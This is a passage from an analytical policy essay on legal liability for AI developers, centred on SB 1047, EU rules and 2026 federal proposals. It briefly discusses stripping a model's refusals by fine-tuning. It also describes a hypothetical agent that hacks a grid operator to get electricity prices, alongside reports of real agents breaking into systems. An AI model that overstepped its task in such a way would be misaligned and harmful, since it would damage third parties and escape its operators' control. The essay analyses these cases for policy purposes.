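| Strict liability, for a firm with only $20 million to lose | 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 | Yes |

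The release is worth far more to society than it costs, but a developer facing strict liability would not go ahead with it. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer would, as long as it trusted the courts not to find fault wrongly. With these figures, courts would have to make that mistake more than 40% of the time before the developer decided against release. That is a high error rate, but a lawyer advising on a new statute has no past decisions from which to estimate the actual rate, and the developer would also have to pay the costs of a lawsuit.

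The firm in the last row cannot lose more than the $20 million it has, so its expected loss is 1% of that, or $200,000, and it publishes. The threat of liability therefore falls mainly on rich developers such as Meta, which are also best able to pay for testing. A foreign developer with no assets that an American court can reach has similarly little to lose.

SB 1047's fines would have had little effect on this calculation. At about $10 million for a first violation, a 1% chance of being fined has an expected cost of only $100,000. The larger threat came from damages, which the bill also let the Attorney General seek, and from private negligence suits, which were possible without the bill.

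### Externalised benefits and subsidies

Strict liability gives a poor result in the example because the developer pays for all the harm but receives only $3 million of the $203 million in benefits. The other $200 million is an externalised benefit, which goes to people who do not pay the developer for it. Ramakrishnan considers this a powerful general objection to strict liability, and a stronger one for general-purpose models than for narrow ones.

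Open weights are an extreme case, though $3 million may understate what a company like Meta gains. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in July 2024 that Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its server and data-centre designs, because suppliers had standardised on them. He expected open models to bring similar advantages. A developer that gains more from openness, even indirectly, can bear more liability before it stops releasing weights.

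Ramakrishnan quotes an answer to the objection from Steven Shavell, an economist of law, and Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI. They would keep strict liability and reward developers separately for the benefits of their releases, which Weil suggests doing through grants, tax credits and prizes. In the example, any subsidy above $2 million would make the release worthwhile again.

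Their approach also prevents a harmful release that negligence can allow. If other people gained only $1 million, the release would do more harm than good, but a developer that had spent its $1 million on care would still expect to make $2 million and would release the model. Negligence prevents this only if the court asks whether the developer should have released the model at all, as well as how carefully it did so.

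Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could measure the benefits of something with so many unpredictable uses, and he expects no such scheme soon. He also argues that a general subsidy would not change a developer's detailed choices. A well-subsidised developer that must pay for every misuse of its code will still train its model to refuse too many innocent programming requests. This second argument is weaker for open weights, because the main choice is whether to publish them, and a government could tie a payment to publication. The benefits would still be hard to measure, because an official would have to estimate the $200 million before anyone had used the model.

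An older and harsher reply is that an activity should stop if it cannot pay for the damage it does. Ramakrishnan traces this argument to an English judgment of 1880. He answers that liability has probably driven vaccines from the market or reduced their supply, even though their benefits were very large.

### The evidence so far

SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody can count the releases it would have prevented. Meta told legislators that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), but this was a general complaint from an interested party and did not commit Meta to any course of action. The AI Alliance, to which Meta belongs, still said after the August amendments that the bill placed undue burdens on open-source development.

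In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union. Andreessen Horowitz cited this as proof that regulation drives developers away. Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, but Axios, which broke the story, reported that the difficulty was data-protection law, particularly whether Meta could train on Europeans' posts. The Irish regulator had asked Meta to pause such training the month before. Meta still released its text-only Llama 3.1 models in Europe.

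The episode supports one step in the objectors' argument, since legal uncertainty did lead a large company to withhold weights. It provides little evidence about the effect of liability for misuse, which was not Meta's reason. Meta could also easily exclude Europeans in its licence and publish everywhere else. Excluding Californians would not have avoided SB 1047, because the bill would have applied to any developer doing business in the state, and Meta has its headquarters there.

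Since 2 August 2025 the EU has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless they are judged to pose systemic risk. A model is presumed to pose such risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. Developers of models in this category must assess and reduce serious risks, whether or not they publish the weights. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

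Open releases have continued. OpenAI published two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, three days after the duties began, though they were probably too small to count as systemic. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and the French company Mistral did the same for Mistral Large 3 a month later. These releases are fair evidence that duties to test and document models do not end open release, but they are much weaker evidence about liability, because the EU rules do not make developers compensate victims of misuse.

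Meta became more cautious about releasing open weights even without a liability law. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Developers can close their models for safety or commercial advantage, so even if they clearly cut back on open releases after a liability law passed, it would be hard to attribute the change to the law.

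The EU's new Product Liability Directive will soon provide a closer test. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software. A third party's part in causing the harm does not reduce that liability. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, to avoid harming innovation and research, according to its preamble. European legislators thus accepted a version of the open-source objection, though only for non-commercial work. The exemption would protect many of the research coalitions that concerned Jernite, but Meta could not count on it because it publishes models as part of its business. The owners of a wrecked power grid could not claim under the directive, however, because it compensates individuals for injury and for damage to property they use privately.

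### Safeguards that survive alteration

The objectors assume that other people can easily undo any safeguard a developer builds into a model. Refusals are easy to remove because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.

Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered text about biological threats out of the training data of fairly small models, then tried to train the knowledge back in. The filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on the subject, and the filtering did not reduce their unrelated abilities. That is about 1,500 times the 200,000 tokens that OpenAI gives as enough to begin changing a model's behaviour, but the two figures come from different models and measure different things. The protection was incomplete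 because a filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone supplied to it.

Filtering would probably work less well against hacking, which relies on general programming ability that no developer wants to remove. The attack on California's grid is therefore likely to be among the hardest misuses to prevent by filtering.

A developer can also test before release how dangerous others could make its model by modifying it. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and found that it still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model. In biology, it added at most a little to what other open models could already do. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model's weights.

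Such a test cannot guarantee that every derivative will be safe, and the Assembly committee doubted that any developer could guarantee this. But the test would have been good evidence of reasonable care under the final text of SB 1047. A developer who got bad results would have had a strong reason to keep the weights private, and Bengio and Mowshowitz would have seen that as the bill working properly.

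## The venture investors' case and its later influence

SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but investors in start-ups led the campaign against it. Most AI start-ups build products on other companies' models, and The Markup reported that open models hold down their costs. So their investors had reason to share the fear that Meta would close its models. Customers of closed models worried about losing access, because the Attorney General could seek a court order shutting a model down. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) warned that businesses relying on the model might be cut off suddenly.

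In a 2024 letter, the National Venture Capital Association counted more than 850 Californian AI start-ups that had raised $31 billion that year alone (NVCA, 2024). A few of them trained expensive models themselves.

### Thresholds and start-ups

Wiener argued that the bill would not affect start-ups because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz called that threshold "largely meaningless", saying that even early-stage AI companies routinely had higher training costs. It cited several companies in its portfolio that had raised well over $100 million. But that money also pays for salaries, research and several generations of models, while the bill counted only the cost of computing for a single model.

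In its letter, the firm misapplied the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. It predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year because at least three existing models exceeded that figure. Google, Meta and OpenAI had trained those three models (Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4) from scratch, so the relevant minimum was 10^26 operations, which none of the models reached. The firm also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, although *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* had already explained that only very large fine-tuning runs created duties.

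Andreessen Horowitz compared the thresholds to export controls of the 1990s, whose definition of a supercomputer would now include a smartphone. A threshold set only in operations does go out of date in this way, but a threshold in dollars exempts larger models as computing gets cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2024 and the price of computing halves every two years, the same training would cost $25 million in 2028, and the bill would no longer cover the model. A developer would then need 4 × 10^26 operations to reach the $100 million threshold.

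The forecast proved right for a few very rich start-ups. Elon Musk's xAI was less than two years old when it released Grok 3 in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI estimated that the training took several times 10^26 operations. Reflection AI raised $2 billion in October 2025 to train open-weight models, enough to pay for a covered one. Other young companies trained models with far less. DeepSeek said the final training run of its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the bill's minimum (six operations per active parameter per token, with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens). Wiener was therefore right about ordinary start-ups, but he overstated his case by saying that the bill covered no start-ups.

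### Vague standards, perjury and legal costs

The firm complained that the bill's definition of AI relied on undefined words such as "outputs" and "environments". Y Combinator said the bill might even cover Google's search algorithm. Wiener answered that the definition resembled the one in President Biden's executive order on AI, and that the thresholds excluded ordinary software anyway. His second point is enough to refute the objection. The complaint that "reasonable assurance" was too vague was fairer, and the August amendments largely addressed it.

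Andreessen Horowitz objected that no standard measures of AI safety existed, so neither auditors nor companies would know what a proper audit involved. This objection still applied after the amendments, because the final text required an audit every year. The Trump administration wants auditors despite the same difficulty. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire them.

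In its letter, the firm also predicted that the threat of perjury would lead start-ups to hire lawyers, who would tell them to list every conceivable risk, and that the state would learn very little from the resulting certificates. The firm cited accounting research in which disclosure beyond a certain level was associated with worse decisions by analysts. The prediction is plausible even if nobody is ever jailed, and developers would still have had some reason to pad the signed statements that replaced the sworn ones in August.

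The letter argued that these costs would favour large companies, which have "armies of lawyers", over start-ups that pay outside counsel and spend most of their money on computing. The costs would indeed weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If compliance cost $3 million a year, that would be 3% of the price of a $100 million training run and 0.3% of a $1 billion one. But 3% is unlikely to decide whether a company trains such a model, and a start-up below the floor would pay nothing. The cost of an uncertain lawsuit could matter much more, but the firm did not estimate it.

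### Leaving California, China and the criminal law

Y Combinator argued that the bill gave developers a "massive incentive" to leave California because companies outside the state would escape it. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was headquartered. Andreessen Horowitz answered that the bill contained no such provision, and that courts presume a state's laws apply only within its borders. The firm also argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce.

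It cited *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) for the constitutional argument. Most Supreme Court justices accepted in that case that such a burden can invalidate a state law, but California still won and kept its ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, including pigs raised in other states. A rule about models offered to Californians might have survived on similar grounds, but duties that began with training in another state would have been harder to defend, especially since the bill did not mention doing business in California.

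To support its claim that companies would leave, the firm noted that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023, and that Apple, HP and Tesla had moved their headquarters or built large sites elsewhere. None of this was a response to AI law, and the venture association's own figure of $31 billion suggests that AI investors still found the state attractive. The association argued that even a slight loss of start-ups could hurt the state budget, which depends heavily on capital gains taxes. According to The Markup, Wiener told a Y Combinator audience that people had also predicted an exodus over California's 2018 privacy law, and said, "That did not happen." The precedent supports his argument, though a privacy law doesn't expose companies to claims over a $500 million disaster.

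Andreessen Horowitz said that Chinese companies were rapidly catching up and that this was the worst time for new burdens. Ion Stoica, who co-founded the AI company Databricks, told The Markup that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, and the best open-weight models are now Chinese anyway. A liability law might have brought this about sooner, but because it happened without one, it isn't evidence of what such a law does.

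The letter also argued that the bill was unnecessary because federal law already punishes people who make weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. But those laws give developers no reason to test their models and, like Ng's rules for applications, do little to compensate victims when the attacker has no money.

### What the other investors added

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, told Brice that liability for developers was "a paradigmatic shift" from 30 to 40 years of policy, and he feared that it would amount to policing software developers. He conceded that it was "maybe" worth doing for AI. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill, described the same history to The Markup as an exemption, saying that the bill held AI companies to the standards that apply to "pretty much all other products". Casado and Gandhi agree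 about how software companies were treated in the past, but that does not settle how to treat a model that can attack a power grid.

Y Combinator's letter, which more than 140 companies signed, took the broadest position. According to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*, the letter argued that AI developers should not be liable for misuse at all. Like Ng's principle, this position would protect even a careless developer.

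The venture association wanted rules to be uniform nationwide. In its letter of 6 August, it pointed to Biden's executive order, which required developers of powerful models to report their safety tests to the federal government, and argued that a state law would add confusion without much safety. Wiener cited the Republican promise to repeal the order as a reason for California to act, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

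The association also criticized an old version of the bill. It objected to the duty to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability and to penalties based on development cost, but the Assembly had removed both weeks earlier. Its complaint that developers could not be responsible for a model after "someone removes all the protections" also applied to later versions.

### Interests on both sides

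Andreessen Horowitz disclosed in its letter that it managed more than $35 billion and held stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, including developers of open models. Casado later admitted to Brice that as a venture capitalist "clearly I've got a bias", and that he should not have been driving the debate. Fei-Fei Li's Fortune essay, however, did not mention the firm's investment in her company, World Labs, as Lovely pointed out in *Lies and deception*, a hostile account of the firm's campaign.

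Opponents made a similar complaint about Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. The center's lobbying arm sponsored the bill, which Hendrycks had helped draft. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, which sells AI safety testing, and the bill would have required developers to hire auditors. In July 2024 he announced that he was giving up his stake in the company.

The investors' financial interest matters most when readers can't check their claims. Only the investors know how their companies would respond to a new law, so their predictions that companies would leave and investment would fall deserve less weight. Anyone can read a statute, so claims about what it requires can be judged regardless of who makes them. Andreessen Horowitz misread the fine-tuning threshold, but its complaint about "reasonable assurance" was fair.

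Lovely's criticism of the firm shows the opposite risk. He was right that the bill did not require developers to prove their models "can't possibly" be used for hazardous purposes, as the firm had said. But he also counted the firm's reading of the shutdown clause as a falsehood, even though the July wording was ambiguous enough for the legislature to rewrite it.

### Disclosure without liability in California

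After the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other academics to lead a group of experts on frontier AI. Li had also signed a proposal by researchers to base policy on better evidence about AI's risks. The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended public disclosure, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. It focused mainly on what the public and the state should know, rather than on who should pay for harm.

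Wiener then wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which addresses most of the objection about start-ups. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

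SB 53 does not make developers liable for harm. If a third party used a model to do $500 million of damage to the power grid, a developer that had followed its published framework would owe nothing under the law. A developer that had ignored its framework would risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation, regardless of the damage. The law gives the grid's owners no new claim, so they would still have to sue for negligence.

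In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz published an essay called *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. That December it published a plan for federal legislation whose first proposal was to punish harmful uses of AI. The plan accepted a national transparency standard for models. States could still police harmful conduct but could not regulate how companies develop models.

### The White House framework of March 2026

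The federal government adopted a similar division on 20 March 2026, when the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress to preempt (override) state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". One clause directly addresses the dispute over SB 1047, saying that states should not be allowed to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". It makes no exception for careless developers. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that the technology industry praised the plan for overriding state laws on developer liability.

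The framework would also preserve states' traditional power to enforce "laws of general applicability" against AI developers and users, including laws on fraud and consumer protection. Negligence law is among the most general of laws. The law firm Proskauer, in *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026), therefore concluded that the proposal would break the chain of liability between a model's maker and a criminal user but stop short of full immunity, with unclear limits. Alston & Bird, another law firm, found it unclear whether the clause would preempt claims against developers at all.

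If California fined the developer for the stranger's crime in the grid attack, the fine would clearly be a penalty, so the clause would forbid it. An ordinary negligence award compensates the victim and is not a penalty in the usual sense. Punitive damages are harder to classify because their purpose is to punish. Under a separate clause, states should not regulate AI development, and a developer could argue that a verdict requiring more testing before release would do so. The Supreme Court accepted a comparable argument about medical devices in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), where it treated duties under state tort law as state requirements that a federal statute could override.

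The framework's effect would depend on the wording of a bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) noted that the framework offers no details on how to turn its proposals into legislation. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill, released two days before the framework, shared many of its aims but differed on liability and included a limited right for private people to sue.

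### Rogue agents and the federal bills

By the autumn the argument had moved to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, after several had broken into other organisations' computers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, until recently the White House's chief adviser on AI, argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Their position is compatible with the March clause, which concerned crimes by third parties. But existing liability law is mostly state law, so if Congress overrode state negligence suits against developers, it would remove much of the law Bessent and Sacks were relying on.

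Existing law may also be too weak for the purpose. Legal experts told Eastland that few precedents establish who must pay for damage by a rogue agent or how careful its developer has to be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it was unsettled whether companies are responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm and whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give.

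Some members of Congress wanted to settle these questions by statute. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley's position put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Days later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

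Support for overriding state law weakened over the same months. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed preempting state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a September Senate draft combined preemption with a duty of care for AI companies. By early December, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it, including Trahan's revised bill. Hashim and colleagues found that none would preempt stronger state laws, which they called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

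They judged the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, to be the strongest of the three. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs had described it in November as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

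This liability differs from the one that opponents of SB 1047 feared. Suppose a company asks an agent to find it a cheaper electricity contract, and the agent breaks into the grid operator's computers to get the prices. Nobody ordered a crime, so the developer cannot blame a criminal user, and the way it trained the agent may well have shaped the behaviour. The objectors' main argument was that a developer cannot control what criminals do with its product. That argument applies to the earlier example, in which a stranger ordered the attack and the model complied, but hardly at all to this one.

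Whether the rule covers misuse depends on whose intention counts. If an action is unintended only when neither the developer nor the user wanted it, the rule doesn't cover the stranger's attack. If it is enough that the developer did not want it, the rule covers nearly all misuse and revives the 2024 dispute. Open weights raise a further problem under either reading. A stranger might fine-tune a published model for a harmless purpose and accidentally make it reckless, so that it harms a third party without anyone wanting it to. A court would then have to decide whether the model was still the original developer's, the same question that SB 1047 tried to answer with its fine-tuning threshold.
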